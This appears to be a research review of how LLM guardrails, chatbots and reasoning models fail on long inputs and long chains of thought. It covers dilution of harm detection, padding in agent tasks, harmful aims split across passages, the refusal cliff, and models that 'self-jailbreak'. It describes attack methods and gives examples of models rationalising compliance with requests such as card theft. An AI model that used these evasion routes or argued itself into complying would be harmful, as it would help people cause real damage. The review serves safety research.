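The theory assumes that every text gives the detector some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful texts give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the detector says "unsafe" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the proportion of harmful texts that the detector flags and F is the proportion of harmless texts that it flags by mistake, then

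d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the detector does no better than chance at separating the groups. A positive c means it is biased towards "safe".

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen is a good example because nearly all its answers were readable. It labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and "controversial" counts as unsafe at the strict setting and safe at the loose one. At the strict setting and 256 words, it flagged 87.9% of harmful texts and passed 84.8% of harmless ones, so F is about 0.152. This gives d′ = 1.17 + 1.03, or about 2.2. The table applies the same formulas to the other results from Chen and colleagues.

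| Setting | Words | Unsafe recall | Safe recall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 256 | 87.9% | 84.8% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
| Strict | 32,768 | 33.5% | 95.3% | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Loose | 256 | 56.5% | 96.4% | 1.96 | 0.82 |
| Loose | 32,768 | 10.3% | 98.9% | 1.04 | 1.78 |

At the strict setting, the guardrail's sensitivity fell as length increased, so it was worse at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. Its criterion also shifted towards answering "safe", which reduced unsafe recall more. The criterion shift alone would have lowered recall from 88% to about 52%, while the loss of sensitivity alone would have lowered it to about 76% and raised false alarms.

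Switching to the loose setting changes only the threshold, so it shows how much d′ falls from a threshold change alone. At 256 words, the switch raises c by 0.89 and lowers d′ by 0.23. The longest texts raise c by 1.12 but lower d′ by 0.95, so the change in threshold doesn't fully explain the lost sensitivity.

The exact size of that loss is less certain. The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among harmful texts as among harmless ones, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption. Data from the two settings allow a rough correction, which makes the fall in sensitivity smaller, from about 2.2 to 1.5. This estimate is fragile because the loose setting produced only 17 false alarms in 1,600 harmless texts at the longest length.

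With the simpler formulas, seven of the eight other guardrails with readable answers show the same pattern, with d′ falling by 0.7 to 1.1 and c rising by 0.8 to 1.4. The eighth, Google's ShieldGemma, flagged nothing at the longest length, so its sensitivity there is unknown.

The criterion c moves even though the guardrail always answers "unsafe" at a margin above zero, because c measures the threshold relative to the evidence. If thousands of words of harmless text lower the margins of harmful and harmless texts alike, both are less likely to exceed the fixed threshold.

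System prompts can also shift the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same formulas to the refusals of 13 chatbots. Across safe and unsafe requests combined, all 13 were more inclined to refuse when the system prompt prioritised refusing than when it prioritised answering. The type of system prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d′. A chatbot's refusal rate can therefore change a lot while its ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones stays almost the same.

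### Averages and maximums

Probes show how a detector can lose harm that is still visible in the model's internal states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If harmful tokens make up a share s of the text and score h on average, while the others score b, the result is

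s · h + (1 − s) · b.

As s approaches zero, the result approaches b, however high h is. The probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks in very long texts (up to about a million tokens).

Other probes used the highest scores instead of the average, so added text could not dilute a strong signal. They missed almost no long attacks, which suggests that the evidence was still present in the long texts. But each extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score, and some of these probes raised false alarms on 8% to 82% of long harmless texts. The best compromise averaged scores over ten tokens at a time and used the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of the long harmless texts.

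Chen and colleagues tried cutting each text into chunks and flagging the whole text if the guardrail flagged any chunk. This restored most of the lost recall, but with the same trade-off. At the longest length, it falsely flagged 35% of harmless texts when chunks were 512 words long and 75% when they were 64 words long. Chunking is useful in practice, but it can't separate dilution from length, because each chunk is both short and undiluted.

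A detector can miss few attacks even in long texts. Kramár and colleagues also asked whole language models to classify the same texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 11.4% and 55.4%. However, the short and long attacks used different requests, and the long texts placed the request near the beginning or end, where guardrails also do best.

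### Why restraint cannot explain the decline

People also miss more signals as a long watch goes on. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s with observers who had to spot rare irregular movements of a clock hand. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces more than 60 years of dispute over the cause. A review in the 1970s found that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and only sometimes lost sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well.

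Some psychologists attribute this decline to depleted mental resources, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* explains. So neither a fall in d′ nor a rise in c is enough to rule out a resource account.

The design of the guardrail experiment does rule out an explanation based on restraint. A human observer gets worse over many decisions, but a guardrail classifies each text once, in a fresh context. Even with no earlier refusals, it misses most of the harm in the longest texts.

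Recall fell about a third as much with the repeated passages as with the same amount of neutral filler, which is hard to reconcile with a resource account in which reading itself causes depletion. The repeated passages also contained far more harmful material, so they should have caused more depletion if exposure to harm uses something up.

Chatbots that miss harm for the same reason will comply with harmful requests more often in long contexts, even if their restraint has not weakened. We cannot tell from guardrails how often this happens.

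## How refusal rates change when the input is long

Unlike a guardrail, a chatbot or an agent has to act on what it detects, so its refusal rate can change for reasons unrelated to detecting harm. In experiments with long inputs, some models refused less, some refused more, and a few hardly changed.

### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that models attempt with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. Its public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that models would rarely fail for lack of skill when the input was not padded. They also ran harmless tasks.

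They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the model completed, from 0 to 1, and had another language model judge whether the tested model had refused. The table shows the results for padding made of random tokens and placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
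| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper reports its refusal rate at 200,000 tokens inconsistently. The abstract gives the rate as about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the starting rate, which would make it about 40%.

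### Refusing and failing

A model may leave a harmful task unfinished because it refuses or because it can't do the task. If R is the refusal rate and A is the share of a task that the model completes when it tries, then roughly

harmful completion = (1 − R) · A.

Harmless tasks provide an estimate of A. For GPT-4.1-nano, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens. This roughly threefold drop matches the one Hadeliya and colleagues measured on harmful tasks. The extra refusals alone would have reduced harmful completion by only 37%, so the loss of ability contributed more. The calculation is rough because a refused task can still earn credit for steps already completed, and models sometimes refuse harmless tasks too.

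Grok 4 Fast is a more extreme case. Its refusal rate fell sharply, but at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it could not have completed harmful ones either. A falling refusal rate is still a bad sign, because a more capable model with the same change would do real damage.

Some of the refusals may not be genuine either. The padding was a mix of unrelated words and scraps of code in several languages. A model that has lost track of its task may reply that it can't help, and a judge could easily count that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals. Their judge, GPT-4.1-nano, is a small model that had trouble recognising GPT-5's refusals when they came with a harmless alternative. The researchers switched to a larger judge for GPT-5 but kept GPT-4.1-nano for the other three models.

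A small share of refusals came after the model had used at least one tool, and this share grew with padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses to publish a false story after researching it has already done part of the work, but its refusal counts the same as an immediate one in the refusal rate.

### Changes in opposite directions

GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose about eightfold with long inputs. If long inputs simply wore down safety training, refusals should have fallen in every model. As in the guardrail tests, there were no earlier refusals that could have used up restraint.

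Both changes could occur because padding makes a model's reply depend less on what the user asked, which would tend to raise a low refusal rate and lower a high one. Whether this is enough to explain Grok 4 Fast's change depends on its disputed refusal rate. If the 40% figure is right, it ended up level with GPT-4.1-nano, as this explanation suggests. If the 10% figure is right, it fell well below GPT-4.1-nano, and something else must have lowered it that far.

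Measuring how often a model refuses harmless tasks would help show whether padding confuses it or makes it more cautious. If padding merely confuses the model, its refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks should converge. If padding makes it more cautious, both rates should rise while the gap between them remains.

GPT-5's refusal rate shows that long padding does not have to affect refusal. However, the researchers accessed the models through different commercial services and could not rule out that some services applied their own safety filters, which may explain part of the difference between models.

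### What the padding contains and where it goes

Hadeliya and colleagues compared four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, related text (Wikipedia articles and textbooks on the task's category), and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order.

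The poor result when the input contained other tasks fits the competition explanation, since those tasks resemble the real one and the model has to keep them apart, even when instructed to ignore them. But some of those tasks were harmful, which may also have made the model more likely to refuse. The comparison uses completion scores, which fall whether the model confuses the tasks or refuses.

Random tokens did more damage than fiction of the same length, even though they contain nothing that competes with the task. Random tokens and blank space are both poor neutral fillers because models rarely see anything like them in training. The large changes in refusal rates with random tokens may therefore overstate the effect of an equally long novel.

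The position of the random tokens also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the tokens came before the task. As with the guardrails, simple dilution does not predict an effect of position. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task makes the model attend across a distance it seldom encountered in training. This agrees with evidence from Du and colleagues that distance can hurt performance even when the model can't attend to the filler.

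### Documents about the same risk

People who use long inputs usually supply documents relevant to their request. Lu and colleagues tested this more realistic case with 1,543 instructions, each paired with web text on the same risky subject. The drop in safety ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 89.9% to 77.7%) to 61 points for Llama 3.1 8B (from 74.2% to 13.4%). Llama 3.1 8B went from the second safest of the eight open models without documents to the second least safe with them.

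Two features of the test exaggerate these losses. One is that a model had to give two safe answers to pass, but only when the input included a document. If the two answers were independent, a model that was safe 74% of the time would pass only 55% of the time, even if the document had no effect. Answers to the same instruction are probably similar, so the requirement lowers the score by less than this, and it can't explain a fall to 13.4%.

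The other feature is that the ability confound applies in reverse. Some instructions asked the model to summarise or rewrite material in the document, so without the document a model may give a harmless answer simply because it lacks the material for a harmful one. Average safety with documents was below 30% for summarising, rewriting, brainstorming and generating text, compared with 46.3% for answering questions.

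To test whether the content of the added text mattered, Lu and colleagues paired each of 400 of the instructions with random words, an unrelated document or its original document, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document. The GPT-4o models were clearly safer with random words or an unrelated document, which had similar effects. For the Llama 3.1 models, the kind of text made relatively little difference, so most of their loss of safety came from adding text of any kind.

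Related text slightly helped guardrails detect harm in the LongGuard experiment, so the GPT-4o models are unlikely to have missed the risky subject. A document about fraud may instead make an answer about fraud seem like ordinary work on a text, or it may provide details that the model would not have offered unprompted.

In a separate test of length, the researchers took 200 cases with contexts of more than 8,000 words, split each context into 100-word paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini score each paragraph's relevance to the safety topic. They then built contexts of increasing length, starting with the most relevant paragraphs. Safety fell steadily in the Llama 3.1 models as the text grew. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then stayed about level.

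The single drop in the GPT-4o models looks more like a response to content than to length, because the first 500 words were also the most relevant. Llama's steady decline is harder to interpret because longer contexts contained more relevant paragraphs in total, but those paragraphs were less relevant on average. Llama's similar results with random words suggest that length was the main cause. A cleaner test would have kept the same 500 relevant words and added only neutral text.

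Lu and colleagues suggest condensing long inputs to their main points, but some ways of shortening text can reduce refusals. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), a method that encodes the context in a compact form cut one Mistral model's refusals of harmful prompts from 62.8% to 10.9%.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

A long text can also conceal what a request is for. Fu and colleagues tested requests stated word for word, as well as versions that spread the information over two to four passages and ended with a neutral question. No single passage in these versions gave the full request, so a model had to infer the aim before it could refuse on those grounds.

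The table shows the share of safe replies for some of the fifteen models. Each figure in the columns for inferred aims is an average across three ways of dividing up the request.

| Model | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no filler | Inferred aim, 16,000 tokens | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
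| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| Average of all fifteen | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the average drop in safety occurs without any filler text. Safety fell from 100% to 55% when models had to infer a request's aim, and by another 13 points when 64,000 tokens of book text were added. Nearly all of that further drop came within the first 16,000 tokens. Length matters much more in some models than in others. In a run of all 520 requests in the collection on three models, including GPT-OSS-120B, average safety for inferred aims fell from 80.6% to 57.1% and then to 47.3% as the input grew.

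These scores can be misleading because they count only full compliance as unsafe, so a model that never works out the aim scores as well as one that refuses. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as safer when the input was longer, perhaps because they failed more often to put the information together.

Fu and colleagues checked three models for this kind of failure by splitting up harmless aims in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash recovered 95% to 100% of them at every length. All the percentages are multiples of five, so each may come from only about 20 tasks, but the results show no sign of a decline large enough to matter. GPT-OSS-120B's safety fell by 51 points over the same lengths. Evidently it could still infer an aim from scattered information but became much more likely to comply with a harmful one.

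When GPT-OSS-20B failed at its lowest reasoning effort, it had usually inferred the aim but not recognised it as harmful. With 16,000 tokens of text, it gave a safe reply in only 7% of cases. A failure to infer the aim would usually count as safe, so such failures can explain very few of the results. The model may also have produced some complete answers by joining up details from the text without considering what they were for.

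Reduced ability on long inputs also confounds the results for requests stated whole in the input. GPT-OSS-20B carried out 95% of harmless stated requests when there was no filler, but only 75% when the input was 64,000 tokens long. At that length, it responded safely to 99% of harmful stated requests, but it may have overlooked some of them.

### Distance between clues, and a reminder

The clues' position in the text made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B's safety, whereas guardrails do worst when harmful passages are in the middle. The distance between clues mattered more. With 16,000 tokens of text and medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B was safe in 79% of cases when the clues were side by side, 57% when they were spread over a quarter of the text, and 58% when they were spread over all of it. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell only from 70% with adjacent clues to 67% with fully spread ones.

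Even when the clues were adjacent, GPT-OSS-120B's safety fell from 92% with 1,000 tokens to 79% with 16,000. The distance between clues therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of length on this model. The rest of the effect could be dilution.

Fu and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety by adding a short system prompt that asked models to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. Averaged over all lengths, safety when the aim had to be inferred rose from 68% to 97% in GPT-OSS-20B, from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. In GPT-OSS-20B's worst condition, with four clues in 64,000 tokens, it rose from 40% to 95%.

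If long inputs caused a general loss of ability, or drained a store of restraint that only a break could refill, one instruction should not help so easily. The models could make the judgement in a long text but often didn't unless prompted. The instruction also made two of them refuse more harmless but sensitive questions. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on these rose from 4.7% to 11.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 2.3% to 13.3%, so part of the gain in safety may come from a lower threshold for refusing.

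Extra safety training had a similar drawback. Two methods designed for reasoning models were tested on a small model. One raised its average safety when the aim had to be inferred from 34% to 82%, but also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41%. The other raised average safety to 55% and refusals of harmless requests to 36%.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers' reports on newer models contain little comparable data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is much harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to trick into harmful answers, "including across longer trajectories", but gives no figures by length.

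OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the closest counterpart to the inferred-aim test, using difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on every set of these conversations. However, the model has to infer intent from a conversation, not from a long document full of unrelated text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides its main tests of harmful requests into single-turn and multi-turn tests, and lists long context as a capability. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in the multi-turn tests. Neither result shows whether a model that refuses a request sent alone would also refuse it in the middle of a 500-page document.

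## Reasoning length and the point at which refusal is decided

Unlike a long document supplied to the model, a chain of thought is written by the model as it works on the request. If resisting a harmful request depletes a limited resource, a model should be less likely to refuse after reasoning about the request for thousands of tokens. Experiments have found both gains and losses in safety with longer reasoning, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers varied or measured the length.

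### Gains and losses

The case for longer reasoning comes mainly from OpenAI, whose deliberative alignment method depends on models reasoning about safety policies. In January 2025, OpenAI's Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that extra reasoning could protect models even without training against particular attacks. They ran o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning. In one set of tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that the model had to ignore, and an attacker filled the block with arguments for a wrong answer. The attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases their success rate fell almost to zero.

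In another of their tests, which is closer to real misuse, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the middle three. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

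Extra reasoning helped little when it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules. An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, which made a general answer acceptable under OpenAI's policies, but the grader still compared that answer with the original request.

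In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled the reasoning length of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, budget forcing, stops the reasoning at a set number of tokens and asks for the final answer. If the model tries to finish sooner, the software adds "Wait" and lets it continue. As the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, Alibaba's QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the stray instructions in its input to about 75%. The prompt had told the model to ignore them, so the reasoning probably helped by bringing it back to that rule.

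Refusal of harmful requests barely changed with the reasoning budget. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. The resource account predicts a decline, since the largest budget allowed 160 times as much reasoning about a harmful request as the smallest.

The chains of thought themselves did become less safe. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. Their explanation needs no loss of restraint. If every token has a chance of at least p of being harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains a harmful one is at least

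1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If the risk at each token, p, stays at one in 10,000, the total risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The total rises only because there are more tokens. To support the resource account, an experiment would have to show that p itself rises as the chain goes on.

Safety losses can also appear in the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that long, harmless reasoning can weaken a model's refusal.

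*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) partly reconciles these findings by suggesting that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. This fits the results for OpenAI's models. It also fits GPT-OSS-120B, which became much safer with more reasoning effort in the longest texts that Fu and colleagues tested. But it explains only why some models gain less robustness than others, not why some seem to lose it.

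### No reasoning, a little and a lot

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several lengths of reasoning in six models with weak safety training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made these models by distillation, which here meant training them on the output of its stronger model, R1. The researchers removed the reasoning by inserting an empty chain of thought. They kept it short by inserting a brief one, which stated that the user had asked for something and that the model could answer without much thought. They made it long by overriding the model's attempts to stop, sometimes adding "Wait", until the model had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

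The table shows the share of safe responses to 310 harmful requests. The last row gives the average for 250 requests that disguised their purpose.

| Model | Usual reasoning | None | Brief | Forced long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
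| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| Average | 41.8% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 61.8% |
| Average, disguised requests | 54.4% | 95.7% | 78.6% | 59.2% |

Both shorter and longer reasoning than usual made the models safer. Forced long chains were safer than the usual ones in all six models, for both direct and disguised requests, although the gain on disguised requests was small. If reasoning used up a limited supply of restraint, the long chains should have been the least safe.

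The advantage of not reasoning is smaller than it looks, because the judge considered the chain of thought together with the answer, and an empty chain can't contain anything harmful. Jiang and colleagues also judged the two parts separately, for these six models and R1 itself. On the direct requests, both parts were safe in 41.1% of responses, and only the answer was safe in another 22.4%. Judged on answers alone, the usual setting was therefore safe 63.5% of the time, still far below 99%.

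Each of the three changes alters something besides length. The word "Wait" cues a model to reconsider, so the gain from forced long reasoning may come from that cue rather than the added length. The brief chain mentions a user who has asked for something, and the wording of a chain's first sentence matters a great deal.

### Why the length a model chooses is misleading

Jiang and colleagues also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. The models chose these lengths themselves, so the decision to refuse or comply can determine the length. A refusal takes a few sentences, while a model that has decided to comply still has to plan and write the answer. The finding therefore doesn't show that long reasoning wears down safety.

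The request can affect both as well. Borderline requests give a model more to weigh, so they draw longer reasoning, and models also comply with them more often. Suppose a model receives 100 clearly harmful requests and 100 borderline ones:

| Request | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Refuses 81 of 90 (90%) | Refuses 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Borderline | Refuses 5 of 10 (50%) | Refuses 54 of 90 (60%) |
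| Both | Refuses 86 of 100 (86%) | Refuses 64 of 100 (64%) |

In this invented example, the model refuses each kind of request ten percentage points more often after long reasoning than after short reasoning. Its overall refusal rate is still lower after long reasoning, because most of the long chains are about borderline requests, which it refuses less often.

Zaremba and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. Asking for more reasoning generally made attacks less successful. But at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. The longest runs may also have come from the hardest cases, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

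The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. On one set of disguised harmful requests in *RAPO* (2026), safety-related sentences made up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when it complied. This is also a correlation and doesn't establish cause, since a model that has settled on complying will spend the rest of its chain on the task.

Asking a model for a certain reasoning length does not solve the problem, because the length it produces often doesn't match the request. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set GPT-5.1 three ceilings from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and the model used 116 to 118 tokens each time. The service had converted the ceilings into effort levels, and all three had the same effect.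 A graph of safety against requested length would be flat for such a model even if reasoning length affected refusal.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", has a better design. It caps the reasoning at set lengths, forces some chains past their natural end, and groups eight unrestricted chains for each question by their actual length. Comparing chains for the same question controls for differences between questions. In a safety experiment, the capped and forced chains would be needed too, because the unrestricted chains alone couldn't rule out that a decision to comply had made the reasoning longer.

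### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues used their probe to track the refusal score from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain of thought. They had trained the probe on internal states from the model's last layer at the final token before the answer. They labeled an example a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Because chains differ in length, they converted each position to a scale from 0 to 100 before averaging the scores.

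The refusal cliff is a late drop in refusal scores in poorly aligned models, after a gradual rise and a level stretch. It occurs at the fixed marker, a few tokens long, that ends the reasoning. Microsoft's Phi models and Qwen3-Thinking, which are better aligned, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

This pattern does not look like gradual depletion. If each step of reasoning used up some restraint, the score should decline along the chain, but it rose and then held. Restraint could still run down unnoticed and fail suddenly once none was left, as a car runs normally until it is out of fuel. The failure would then come after a certain amount of reasoning, partway through the longest chains. In these models it came at the closing marker, whatever the length of the chain.

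Gradual dilution doesn't fit either. Adding five closing tokens to a 1,000-token chain lengthens it by 0.5%, so simple dilution would lower a passage's share of attention by only about that much.

Length did have some effect. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short in two of the R1-distilled models and made them answer at once, the fall was smaller and the models refused more often. A longer chain may contain more arguments for complying, or more of a draft answer, which would compete with the rest of the model's own text when the model reaches the closing marker.

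The researchers traced the fall to a small set of attention heads that lower the refusal score at the closing marker. Switching off a small fraction of heads cut harmful answers to below 10%. The models could therefore still refuse at the end of their reasoning, which would have been impossible if refusal depended on something that had run out. The tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the altered models also refused more harmless ones. Removing many heads could also make a model's output collapse into nonsense, which would reduce harmful answers without the model refusing.

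### Whether the probe works in mid-reasoning

The level stretch in the middle is harder to interpret than the fall. Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on final tokens, then applied it to hundreds of positions unlike any in its training data. This makes it even less clear whether a high score in mid-reasoning means the model will refuse or only that the subject is harmful.

The probe must be responding to more than the subject's harmfulness, because the score falls at the closing marker even though the subject is as harmful as it was a few tokens earlier. The marker alone can't be the cause, because the score doesn't fall in well-aligned models. The score may shift from mostly reflecting recognition of harm during the reasoning to mostly reflecting the coming answer at the end. The cliff would then be partly a change in what the probe measures. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models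 represent harmfulness and refusal separately makes this more plausible.

When the experiment cut the reasoning short and made models answer at once, those with high mid-reasoning scores refused more often, which seems to support the probe. But Jiang and colleagues found that the same family of models refuses nearly all harmful requests when it has no chance to reason at all, so having to answer immediately may produce refusals regardless of the score.

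A better probe would be trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, at many points in the reasoning. One could also skip the probe, stop the model at a given point, let it finish from there many times, and count the refusals.

### Resampling the decision

Yamaguchi and colleagues took the second approach. They gathered 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five existing datasets, and added 500 more borderline ones for their first test. Each of four open models wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain, for up to 25 answers to each request. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four, scored every answer, including its own, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

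If a model decides whether to refuse before it starts to reason, the reasoning chain it writes should not affect the decision. Answers that follow the same chain should vary about as much as answers that follow different chains. The table compares the two kinds of variation, each measured as the standard deviation of the scores for each request, averaged over all requests.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all chains | Spread within one chain |
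|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Scores varied less within a chain than across all answers in all four models, which suggests that the content of the chain affects the decision. But some of the difference comes from small samples. If a model fully complies in just one of 25 answers, the spread across all of them is 0.196, while the average spread within a chain is 0.08, even if the chain has no influence.

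More convincing evidence comes from requests for which some chains always led to refusal and others always led to compliance. If the chain had no influence and each answer were an independent choice between refusing and complying, a complete set of 25 answers would split this way in fewer than one in a million requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 requests that met strict criteria for this pattern in each of the two models they studied further, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

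For 32 such requests per model, they then looked for when the outcome was settled. They kept only the first sentence of a chain and let the model write the rest ten times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The spread of outcomes shrank sharply near the start in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after a single sentence, but narrowed gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS-20B.

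Small differences in wording could decide the outcome in the distilled model. For a request for instructions on identity theft, the average score over 15 completions was 0.00 when the reasoning chain began with "someone is asking me" how to do this, and 0.98 when it began with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it. The same two openings gave averages of 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model.

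In the published examples, openings that mentioned a person making the request mostly led to refusal. Openings that treated the request as the model's own task mostly led to compliance, although several of these gave mixed results. This may explain part of the benefit of brief reasoning in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because the sentence their software supplied mentioned the user.

A single sentence is too short for depletion or dilution to have much effect. When one sentence settles whether the model refuses, the length of the rest of the chain is a by-product of that decision. Later reasoning could matter more in GPT-OSS-20B, where the pattern is gradual, but its chains moved towards refusal in some cases and compliance in others, whereas depletion would push them only towards compliance.

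Other work also found that early decisions last. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that once a short opening is fixed, the reasoning that follows tends to continue towards the same outcome, whether refusal or compliance, and concludes that thinking does not meaningfully improve safety decisions. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that the written chain of thought itself reinforces refusal in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A decision made in the first sentence can therefore last because the text already written affects what the model generates next.

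These results may not apply to most requests. The sentence-by-sentence test used only requests for which the chain was known to decide the outcome, and a model may treat requests it nearly always refuses differently. The two models may differ because of their training, as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest, since a distilled model learns to imitate the form of another model's deliberation. But GPT-OSS-20B is also the larger of the two, so size could explain the difference.

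This seems to conflict with the refusal cliff, which Yin and colleagues studied in R1-Distill-Llama-8B among other models. The model's decision seems to come in the first sentence when measured by resampling, but at the last moment when measured by the cliff. The results can both hold because resampling lets the model finish its reasoning and shows where the chain is heading, whereas cutting the chain short shows what the model would answer immediately. A chain can be heading for compliance from its first sentence even though the model would still refuse if it had to answer halfway through. The high refusal score in mid-reasoning is then a poor forecast of the final answer, but it may be a fair description of what the model would do at that moment.

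### Models that argue themselves into complying

The reasoning text often shows how a model gets from recognising harm to complying. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe models that talk themselves out of refusing, even though the user has not tried to persuade or deceive them. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model acknowledged that this was a serious crime, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and helped. Other reasoning chains treated the request as hypothetical or as material for a story.

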